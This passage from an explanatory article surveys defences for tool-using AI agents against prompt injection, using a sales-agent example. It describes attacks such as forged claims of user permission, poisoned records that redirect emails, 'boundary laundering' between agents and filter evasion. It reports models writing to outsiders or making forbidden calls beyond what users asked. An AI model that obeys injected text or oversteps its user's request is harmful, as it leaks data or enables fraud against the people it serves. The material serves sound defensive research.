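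The extra training thus left this model worse at two things an assistant should do. The researchers tentatively suggest that it learned to resist a particular style of attack rather than to judge whether an action was within the user's request. SecAlign also replied to 85.1% of the emails that did not falsely claim permission, so that claim does not explain most of the failures. The model mainly ignored the limits of what the user had asked for. The developer's instructions in this test also told both models to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. The result concerns one form of training on one 70-billion-parameter model and may not hold for Opus 5 or Astra.

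Clear limits also helped in another experiment, which involved no attacker. A colleague's email contained two requests, one within the assistant's authority and one that required writing to somebody outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A company could put a rule like this in the agent's standing instructions so that a sales manager wouldn't have to remember it.

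Showing the agent earlier examples of legitimate requests also helps, though less reliably. In 300 further scenarios, the user gave the agent a general area of responsibility, and someone then made a request outside it. Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no earlier exchanges and 7.0% after seeing examples of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

### Classifiers that scan tool results

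A company can also put a filter between the application and the model. The filter is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. It reads each tool result before the agent does, estimates the probability that it contains an attack, and blocks the result if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Dingeto and Leeney trained such a filter, AgentRedGuard, on 660 attacks from their benchmark and 3,070 harmless tool results. It has 142 million parameters, which is tiny by language-model standards, and typically takes about 39 milliseconds per result on an ordinary processor. In tests on four applications left out of the training, including Salesforce, it caught 132 of 133 attacks. Of four existing open-source filters tested on the same attacks, two caught none, one caught two, and the fourth caught 13 but also blocked 15 of 110 harmless results.

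They then replayed the same injected text, with the filter on and off, in the scenarios where an attack had worked at least once. The filter cut the attack success rate on Haiku 4.5 from 87.1% to 11.0%, and by similar amounts on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the ACME scenario, the filter intercepted the note and the agent sent the summary to the real account owner.

AgentRedGuard rarely raised false alarms. It blocked none of the 110 harmless results from realistic runs and one of the 404 harmless artificial ones. Because the realistic sample was small, the true false-alarm rate in such runs could still be as high as 2.7%. A sales team might accept that rate, unless the blocked results included enquiries from good customers.

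The fall to 11% is probably the best case, because the attacker wrote the injected text before the filter was in place and could not adapt to it. Published defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed when researchers let attackers adapt.

There are signs that AgentRedGuard would also be less effective against unfamiliar attacks. Its makers say the benchmark's attacks share recognisable features, such as imitation audit entries and compliance-sounding addresses, which the filter learned to spot. It caught 90.0% of attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash and 85.5% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, neither of which had contributed to its training. On the 50 cross-application scenarios, it caught 88.2% of the injected tool results. These rates are high, but all the attacks came from language models working from the same kinds of description. A person writing in a different style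 might get more attacks past the filter, but nobody has measured how many more.

A more basic limit is that the filter doesn't receive the user's request. Dingeto and Leeney tried giving it the request along with the tool result, and its accuracy appeared to be perfect. Then they swapped the requests around and found that it had learned to recognise which set of examples a text came from. After they corrected for this, the request had no effect on the filter's output. They concluded that a classifier small enough to run on every tool result can't make use of a comparison between the result and the request.

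The paired emails show the same limit in two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how often each filter gave the email with the false claim a higher score than an email without one. The filters did so 43% and 59% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a harsh test, because a claim that the assistant may reply isn't an attack if the user really did give permission, and the filters saw only the email. No amount of training would let a filter check that permission from the email alone. A larger model used in place of the filter can also fail, as PromptArmor's test of the Agent Builder guardrail showed.

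### The argument that agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some attacks contain nothing a careful reader could recognise, so better training and filters would not be enough even if they eventually stopped every recognisable injection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The sentence about approval is not an instruction, and if it is true, the agent should process the refund. The email is an attack if the sentence is false, but its wording is the same either way.

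Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base the argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, the norms of a situation determine whether information may be shared, based on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions for passing it on. The two researchers ask the same five questions about an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them, such as a claim of permission nobody gave.

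The proof compares two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same things, including the results of any checks it can make. A certain action is appropriate in one but harmful in the other, where an attacker has created the same appearance. Because the agent can't distinguish the situations, it has the same probability p of acting in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. A more intelligent model has the same limit, because the information it needs is missing.

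In the email test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker and tried to get another copy of Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 150 scenarios where the user had asked only for information. For each scenario, the attacker had three series of up to 15 tries and received comments after each. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user. The attacker's best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

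These rates are alarming, but the action was usually a routine confirmation, and the agent had been told not to ask the user about it. The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 would email a customer list to a stranger because of a forged message. Many of these failures were also avoidable in principle, because an assistant that can search the user's sent mail could check whether the quoted message exists.

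The researchers' title is stronger than their theorem. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that two indistinguishable situations exist in every deployment. They also say that extra verification can remove the ambiguity. They expect such situations to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but still a forecast. The theorem also isn't specific to language models, since a human assistant with the same email and no telephone couldn't tell the two situations apart either.

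Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument therefore differs from David C's, which is about whether models can keep instructions apart from data. Theirs would hold even for a model that separated the two perfectly, so a score of zero on a benchmark of recognisable attacks would not refute it. Progress like that of Opus 5 and Astra is directly relevant to David C's doubt, though it hasn't removed it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI itself said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

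How much this trade-off matters for the sales manager's agent depends on the action. A stranger's enquiry should almost never cause the agent to send out all of the company's open opportunities, so the agent can refuse every time and lose almost nothing. In the ACME scenario, the agent can check without relying on the note, because Salesforce stores the account owner in a separate field and the agent can look up that person's address.

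A partner's change of bank details is a harder case because real partners do announce such changes by email, and a forged announcement can look exactly the same. An agent that always updates the account will sometimes send a commission to a thief, and one that never does will delay payments to real partners. More training won't enable the agent to tell which emails are genuine, but a call to a number the company already has on file might.

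## Keeping outside text from steering powerful tools

Training and filters make a model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, but some injections will still succeed. Other defences assume this and limit what the injected text can make the agent do. Some keep the text away from the model that chooses tool calls. Others track where each piece of data came from and refuse calls that depend on a disallowed source.

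### A planner and a reader

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent into two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives text from outsiders. A reader model with no tools processes that text.

When the sales manager asks for notes on the week's enquiries, the planner has ordinary software fetch them from HubSpot and pass them to the reader to summarise. The planner receives only a name for the enquiries, such as "enquiries_1", and never their text. If an enquiry contains an instruction to search Salesforce, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't search anything.

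An outsider can still mislead the reader into leaving out an enquiry or describing a fraudulent company as a trusted partner. If the planner uses the reader's answer in a later tool call, the outsider can affect that call too. Suppose the planner asks the reader to find an address in an email, then sends a document to that address. The outsider can choose who receives the document, even though they did not make the agent send it.

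### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, deals with both problems by having the planner write a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which runs as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python, before any tool has run.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
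3. Where the plan needs information from a piece of text, the interpreter gives the text to the reader, which returns an answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the arguments and their records and allows or refuses the call.

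In their example, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the reader find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. Someone who can write in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but might get the reader to return a different address. A policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients stops this, because the address came from the channel. It also stops the message when the address really is Bob's. The message would go through only if the user supplied the address or the plan took it from a source the company trusts, such as a staff directory.

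The policies are a separate layer that a company has to write. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains that without them, CaMeL still keeps the planner and reader apart but does not check where data goes. The reader's answers also have to keep the records of the text they came from. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle in a related system, so that an attacker can't use the reader to make a stranger's text trusted.

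### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack applications. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as making a payment or a reservation, and attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. The tests measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save money, they gave the planner three attempts at a working plan instead of the usual ten. CaMeL's developers had reported a completion rate of about 35%, so the reduced number of attempts explains only a small part of the drop.

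Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks with no attacks present, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the plan ran but did not do what the user wanted. Policies blocked 17 more, and probably most of the remaining nine. CaMeL therefore fails some tasks because planning without seeing the data is hard, and others because harmless tasks can break its policies. A better model helps mainly with the planning failures.

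In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the first drawback separately by running CaMeL with no policies. On AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent assigns professional tasks to four specialists, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. They also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planner must write code to handle results it hasn't seen. A company with custom Salesforce tools would have to write these descriptions for its own tools.

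CaMeL's benefit is harder to measure on recent models. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, no attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may simply be too weak, since other researchers have used adaptive attacks to break every frontier model they tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against added steps doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is.

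Refusing an action partway through a plan can leave the task half done. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs and has the planner repair it if necessary. It could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies as checks made before the run. Others depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python for plans, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove in advance how data will move.

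### Labels and the information-flow rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, whose planner chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Information-flow control means tracking where data came from and who may receive it, and blocking operations that break those limits. FIDES gives each piece of data a two-part label showing whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

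When the agent combines data, the result is labeled trusted only if every input was trusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The rule for sending data is that a call may run only if trusted input chose it and every recipient may see the data it carries. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of people who may read the data, the second condition is

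R ⊆ S,

which means that everyone in R must also be in S. For a call that changes records without sending anything out, only the first condition matters. Costa and colleagues apply one or both conditions depending on the tool.

If an agent read everything directly, one untrusted enquiry would make its whole context untrusted, and it would soon be unable to act. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner when the data's label is stricter than the context's. The planner sees a variable name instead, and can pass that variable to other tools or to the reader. It can also open the variable, but then the context becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer make calls that require a trusted choice.

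### The rule applied to the sales agent

In Kolhe's example, the labels might look like this:

| Item | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The HubSpot enquiry | No | Sales staff and the person who wrote it |
| The Salesforce opportunities | Yes | Sales staff |
| The outside address | No, because it came from the enquiry | Sales staff and the person who wrote it |

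First, suppose the agent reads the enquiry directly, without hidden variables. Its context becomes untrusted. The injected text then makes it search Salesforce, which the company may allow because a search changes nothing and sends nothing out. The context now contains opportunity records that only sales staff may read. When the model tries to send them to the outside address, the call fails both conditions, and failing either one is enough to block it. Untrusted text was in the context when the model chose the call, and the recipient is not a member of the sales staff.

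With hidden variables, the attack ends earlier. The planner never sees the enquiry, so it has no reason to search Salesforce.

In other attacks, one condition can block what the other allows. If an enquiry tells the agent to change a partner's bank details, no outsider receives any data, so only the first condition blocks the change. In the ACME scenario from AgentRedBench, the user asked for an email, so the choice to send one is trusted. But if the planner lets the reader take the address from the poisoned note, the second condition stops the summary from going to an outsider, even if nothing recognises the line in the note as an attack.

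The second condition also stops the agent from publishing opportunities on a HubSpot landing page, which a destination allowlist would let through. The page's recipients are the general public, who don't have permission to read the opportunities.

All of this depends on correct labels. Labeling a Salesforce note "trusted" would be a mistake if a salesperson has pasted a prospect's email into it, so the company would need to label the note separately from the amount and closing date. Costa and colleagues had an easier job because they could mark a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't do that because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. Their results therefore show that the rule works when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right.

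Some connected tools may supply no labels. *APPA* (2026) keeps a list of the unlabelled sources that have contributed to the agent's work. Its checks are conservative, so any call it allows would also pass if the missing labels were filled in. This lets a company label its connectors gradually.

The rule does not stop some attacks, even when every label is correct. An enquiry can still distort the summary that the manager reads. Someone who can observe which calls the agent makes may also learn a little about private data, for example if the agent contacts only customers whose contracts are about to end. FIDES blocks direct flows of data but not this indirect kind. Both FIDES and CaMeL also trust the tools and their descriptions, so neither protects against a malicious connector.

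### The tasks FIDES lost

Costa and colleagues tested a standard AgentDojo attack on agents using GPT-4o, excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The attack succeeded 152 times on an ordinary agent, 21 times on FIDES with the rule switched off, and never on FIDES with the rule on. Hiding text from the planner therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the planner sometimes opened a variable containing an injection, and only the rule stopped it from acting on what it read.

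| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rule | FIDES with the rule | Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The first three columns of percentages show tasks completed without an attack. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rule. A company that has no such protection today would instead compare FIDES with the unprotected agent, and FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than that agent on average across the four environments.

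Some of the losses came from mistakes by GPT-4o, which confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. In one Slack task it fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and this made the context untrusted. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score in the travel environment from 41% to 68%.

Other losses were intended. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to make a payment. Once the agent has read the file, the rule blocks the payment. Even a better model couldn't complete these tasks without breaking the rule, which forbids following instructions from an untrusted file.

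### "Do what the customer asks in this email"

Sales staff give agents tasks like this too. Suppose a buyer at ACME emails the manager to ask for a copy of her latest quote, a call on Thursday and a correction to her phone number. The manager tells the agent to do what the buyer asks. A planner that can't read the email can't choose the right tools, so the company has to relax the first condition and let outside text influence the choice of tool calls.

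One way is to give the reader a fixed list of options. For this agent, the four options might be to send the customer her own quote, book a call, update a phone number, or pass the email to a person. The reader returns the options that match, and the planner sees only those. FIDES supports such answers, including a plain yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and any combination of four options carries four bits, neither of which is enough to hold a new instruction.

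An outsider can now trigger any action on the menu, so the risk depends on the most dangerous one. The email also supplies the details of each action, such as the new phone number. A false phone number is a nuisance, but a menu that let customers change bank details would make the payment fraud possible again.

The company can keep the second condition while relaxing the first. It labels ACME's quote as readable by the sales staff and the ACME buyer, and opportunities with other customers as readable only by the staff. The agent can then send the buyer her own quote. If someone claims to be her from another address, the agent can't send them the quote, because that address isn't on the label. An attacker who has taken over her mailbox would receive the quote, but not other customers' data. Costa and colleagues note that, in general, the second condition alone limits the damage from injection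 but doesn't prevent it.

The menu fails when a customer asks for something nobody anticipated. The manager could then read the email and approve it as an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this endorsement, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Endorsing the email takes one decision instead of the ten needed to approve each action separately.

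Endorsement brings back much of the original risk, because the planner now treats the whole email as trusted. If the email contains hidden text, the manager may endorse an instruction without seeing it. The approval screen would need to show exactly the text the planner will receive. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work.

Prudentia's developers measured how much labels can reduce the need for human approval. Their agent builds on FIDES but also tells the planner the rules, so that it can look for a plan that complies. In AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals in an average run of the benchmark, compared with 18.8 for FIDES. The first agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia completed 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many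 approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

Kolluri and colleagues ran that test without human participants. They counted the approvals from the agents' logs and assumed that a person would approve every harmless action and stop every malicious one. Real users get tired of approval requests and start to click through them. This makes reducing the number of requests more valuable, but users will still approve some malicious actions when they click through the requests that remain.

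### Twin Agent's short hints

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent, published in July 2026, relaxes the separation differently. Its Explore Agent reads outsiders' text but can't take consequential actions, and its Safe Agent takes those actions without seeing the text. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in the AgentDojo tests. A language-model detector checks the hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection. The hint can be short because the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and only has to add what is missing for the next step.

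The design kept far more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, the defended agent completed 62.9% of tasks, about as many as the undefended agent, and attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. On 60 customer-records and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 completed 95.0% with or without the defence, which cut successful attacks from six to two.

The security claim assumes that an attacker can't find a text that fits in a hint, gets past the detector and misleads the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues tested this on an agent that repairs software, using attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The Explore Agent copied the malicious hint in every test, but the full attack succeeded in only 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks worked again. They attributed the successes to chance,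 but an attacker who can submit many forms could keep trying until one works.

Those attacks tried to make the agent write or delete a file. For a sales agent, false facts are also a risk. A customer's name and a wrong email address fit easily into 100 characters, and a detector that looks for suspicious instructions might not flag them. The published tests don't cover this case, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee. In the software tests, the design also cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

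### Meta's Rule of Two

Labels and plans require new software around the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser rule that a company can apply by looking at the list of tools. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

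If a task needs all three properties, the agent must be supervised by a person or subject to another reliable check. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes changing records, so the rule also covers an agent that writes a false entry in Salesforce.

The manager's original task satisfies the rule if the company removes the tools the task doesn't need. To write notes on the week's enquiries, the agent has to read untrustworthy text and private data, but it doesn't have to change or send anything. An agent may also switch properties during a session, as long as no attack can complete the chain. In Meta's example, an agent uses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

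The rule is coarse because it doesn't track individual pieces of data. An agent that can read one customer's phone number has the second property, and so does one that can read every opportunity. Meta also warns that an agent can follow the rule and still give users false information, and that a person may approve a harmful action without thinking.

### Splitting the agent

A company that wants all three capabilities could divide them among several agents. Giving each application its own agent would not be enough, because an agent with only the HubSpot connector would still have all three properties. The company has to divide the tools by what they can do:

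| Agent | What it can do | Untrustworthy input | Private data | Changes or sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry agent | Read HubSpot and Gong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records agent | Read and update selected Salesforce fields | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing agent | Publish HubSpot pages | No | No | Yes |

Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two as long as it works alone. The records agent must also avoid web leads and notes that may contain text from outsiders.

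Suppose the manager wants the enquiries recorded in Salesforce. The enquiry agent writes a summary and passes it to the records agent, which then has all three properties because the summary may contain a stranger's instruction. Giving the records agent a fresh session doesn't help if that session begins with the summary. If the records agent then passes opportunities to the publishing agent, there is again a route from a HubSpot enquiry to a public page.

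PromptArmor's Agent Builder test showed this with ordinary agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can happen even when every agent uses CaMeL. They built a system with a coordinator, one agent that could query a database, and another that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

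The first two agents worked correctly. Their planners never saw the database's contents, and their plans were the same with and without the attack. But the coordinator's plan put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planner read the injected instruction and planned an email to the outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next.

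They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted text is vulnerable for some user request. The proof doesn't show how often such requests occur. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. Every remaining successful attack involved boundary laundering.

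One defense, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. For example, the coordinator might tell the next agent to send "the provided content" to Julie and attach the summary as a variable that the agent's planner can't read. The interpreter refuses any message whose wording depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded in 949 trials on each of five models, although the trials used only the benchmark's fixed attacks. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 3.2 percentage points beyond the drop from separate CaMeL agents, and by less than one point for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

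This works because the same software controls both ends of the exchange, but that software does not control how Gong writes its summaries. If Gong does not send labels with them, the company can't tell which sentences came from a salesperson and which from a prospect, so it has to treat the whole summary as untrusted.

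## Checking each action before it runs

Planners, readers and labels limit what outside text can influence. A company can also leave the model unchanged and check each tool call before it runs. The check only has to determine whether the agent is allowed to take that specific action. It doesn't have to detect an injection or identify why the model made the request.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

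If the company gives the sales manager's agent an email tool for answering enquiries, the administrator who approves the tool decides only that the agent may send email. The model chooses the recipient, subject and text of each message. A list of approved tools therefore allows the agent to send a summary to ACME's account owner or the same summary to a stranger. *ToolFence* (2026) describes the same problem with payments, where a model that may use a money-sending tool can name any recipient. A token's scopes don't solve this because they restrict only the kinds of operation the agent may perform.

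Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether the agent may make a particular call with its actual arguments. This check has to run after the model has written the arguments and before the tool acts, which is where *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) places it. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts reading data among the actions that need authorization. In Kolhe's example, refusing the search for opportunities would leave the agent with nothing to send.

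A rule in the agent's instructions is weaker than a check in the software that runs its tools. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that uses both. The model's instructions require a signed token for risky calls, and the software separately blocks any risky call without a valid token, whatever the model has concluded. In a test with a forged record in the context, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-nano attempted the forbidden call every time and GPT-4.1-mini did so 99.4% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

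### What three toolkits check by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), independent security researcher David Mellafe Zuvic examined whether popular software for building agents makes such a check by default. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe.

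LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit all control which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks a call's arguments against a policy before running it. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of actions and relies on the limits of the company's Stripe key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

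To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed model output containing a call to change the account where a merchant receives its money. LangChain ran the call on a simulated merchant system, and the account changed. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

He doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability. The toolkits leave this check to whoever builds the agent, and a LangChain developer can add a human approval step. He didn't examine Stripe's hosted MCP server, which may check more.

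### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, refused the same call. It uses no language model and makes these checks in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account or a recipient, must be on a list of permitted values.
3. The amount of a payment or refund must be an ordinary number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires an idempotency key, a code that identifies repeats of the same request, a trusted source must have supplied one.
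5. A call runs only if it passes every check, so an error in the check also stops it.

An early version had a bug that let through NaN, a value that programs use for "not a number". A rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling accepts NaN, because NaN isn't greater than anything. Accepting only amounts within the range avoids this bug.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 fixed attempts to get past it, including some with misspelled tool names or odd characters in account numbers. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 tried for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls; of the rest, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but with so few calls tested, it could still wrongly refuse as many as 26% of legitimate calls.

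The zeros are believable because persuasive wording has no effect on a program that compares an account number with a list. But every unauthorized call in these tests broke a rule in the policy, so the tests didn't measure harm done with permitted values. One person designed the program, the attacks and the measurements, and all the payments were simulated.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when injected text presented it as necessary for the user's task. The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. Rates for individual models ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1 for GPT-4o-mini. Companies that run agents at high volume have a reason to choose cheaper models, but he doesn't know which models any vendor uses. He gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and the figures come from his own benchmark.

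In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action 2.7% of the time when the injected text was crude and 45.9% of the time when it seemed to serve the task. A company that tests its agent only with crude injections could therefore conclude that it doesn't need to check each call.

### A policy for the sales agent

For the sales manager's agent, a policy might look like this:

| Action | Runs without asking | Needs the manager's approval | Refused |
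|---|---|---|---|
| Read Salesforce | Company name, owner and status, for up to 25 records per task | More than 25 records | Deal amounts and closing dates |
| Edit Salesforce | Notes and follow-up dates, for up to 25 records per task | Deal status | Bank details, email addresses, deletions |
| Send email | To colleagues and to customer contacts whom staff have confirmed | The company's standard reply to a new address | Any other email to a new address |
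| Publish through HubSpot | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

In Kolhe's attack, the agent searches for opportunities and their deal amounts, so the check blocks the search. If the attacker tries to get only company names, the search may succeed, but the check blocks the email because the address is new and the message isn't the standard reply. The agent can't publish the names either.

The record limit reduces the damage when another rule fails. In Capsule's PipeLeak demonstration, a single form entry made the agent take lead records in bulk, according to the article reposted on longform.social. Claw Times reports that Capsule found no cap on the amount. The limit has to apply to the whole task, because an agent limited to 25 records per call could still collect 1,000 in 40 calls. ScopeGate's money ceiling has this weakness because it applies to each payment separately, whereas *ToolFence*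 also gives permitted calls a budget.

Suppose a real buyer writes from a company that has never been in touch. ScopeGate can only allow or refuse a call, so it would block any email to her until somebody changed the list. The policy in *Agentao* (2026) adds the option of asking a person, which the table uses here. The manager sees the new address and approves the standard reply.

That approval should cover only this message. If it added the buyer to a list of trusted recipients, an attacker could pose as a buyer, get approved and use a second enquiry to collect other customers' data. Even a confirmed customer might try this. To prevent it, the check would have to identify whose data an email contains, which requires the kind of labels that FIDES uses.

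Some harmful edits pass every rule. An enquiry might make the agent postpone the follow-up date on the company's largest deal by a year. The rules would allow this because the agent has permission to change follow-up dates and changes only one record. Limiting new dates to the next month would reduce the harm, but the agent could still choose a wrong date within that limit. *ActGov* (2026) also checks where a value came from, because the same value can be harmless from the user and malicious from a stranger's email. This would catch more such edits, though ActGov relies on a language model to classify the source. A history of changes would at least let staff reverse the edit once they noticed it.

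### Where the policy must come from

In AgentRedBench's ACME scenario, a policy that took its list of permitted recipients from the altered Salesforce note would have allowed the attacker's address. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation.

This is harder for a company that uses its customer database as its list of recipients, because web forms and copied enquiries add strangers' addresses to it. The policy therefore accepts only contacts whom staff have confirmed and doesn't let the agent change email addresses.

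A fixed policy also can't fit every task. In *ToolFence*, a model writes a new policy for each request. Like CaMeL's planner, it receives only the user's words and the tool definitions, never outsiders' text. If the manager asks the agent to send a summary to Ana, the policy could permit sending it only to her. The model can still misunderstand the manager, and the method relies on trustworthy tool definitions, as CaMeL and FIDES do. *ToolFence* would also break Mellafe Zuvic's rule, which is meant to hold even if someone has tampered with the model. A sales team could combine the two approaches, using a fixed policy to set the outer limits and a policy for each task to narrow them.

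### What an approval screen has to show

When the agent asks to email a new address, the manager needs to know where the request came from, what data it would send and who would receive it. A screen that shows only "Send email?" gives the manager no reason to refuse. A useful screen would show that the manager asked for notes on enquiries, and that the agent is now asking to send 25 customer names to an address found only in Tuesday's web form.

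The source of the request is the hardest part to show because the call doesn't include it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

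They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
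| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more information. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helped. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

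The volunteers saw accurate statements that the researchers had prepared. In practice, software has to work out the combined effect. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a confident but wrong statement, but they have not tested this.

The approval also has to apply to exactly what the person saw. The software in *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the approval is no longer valid.

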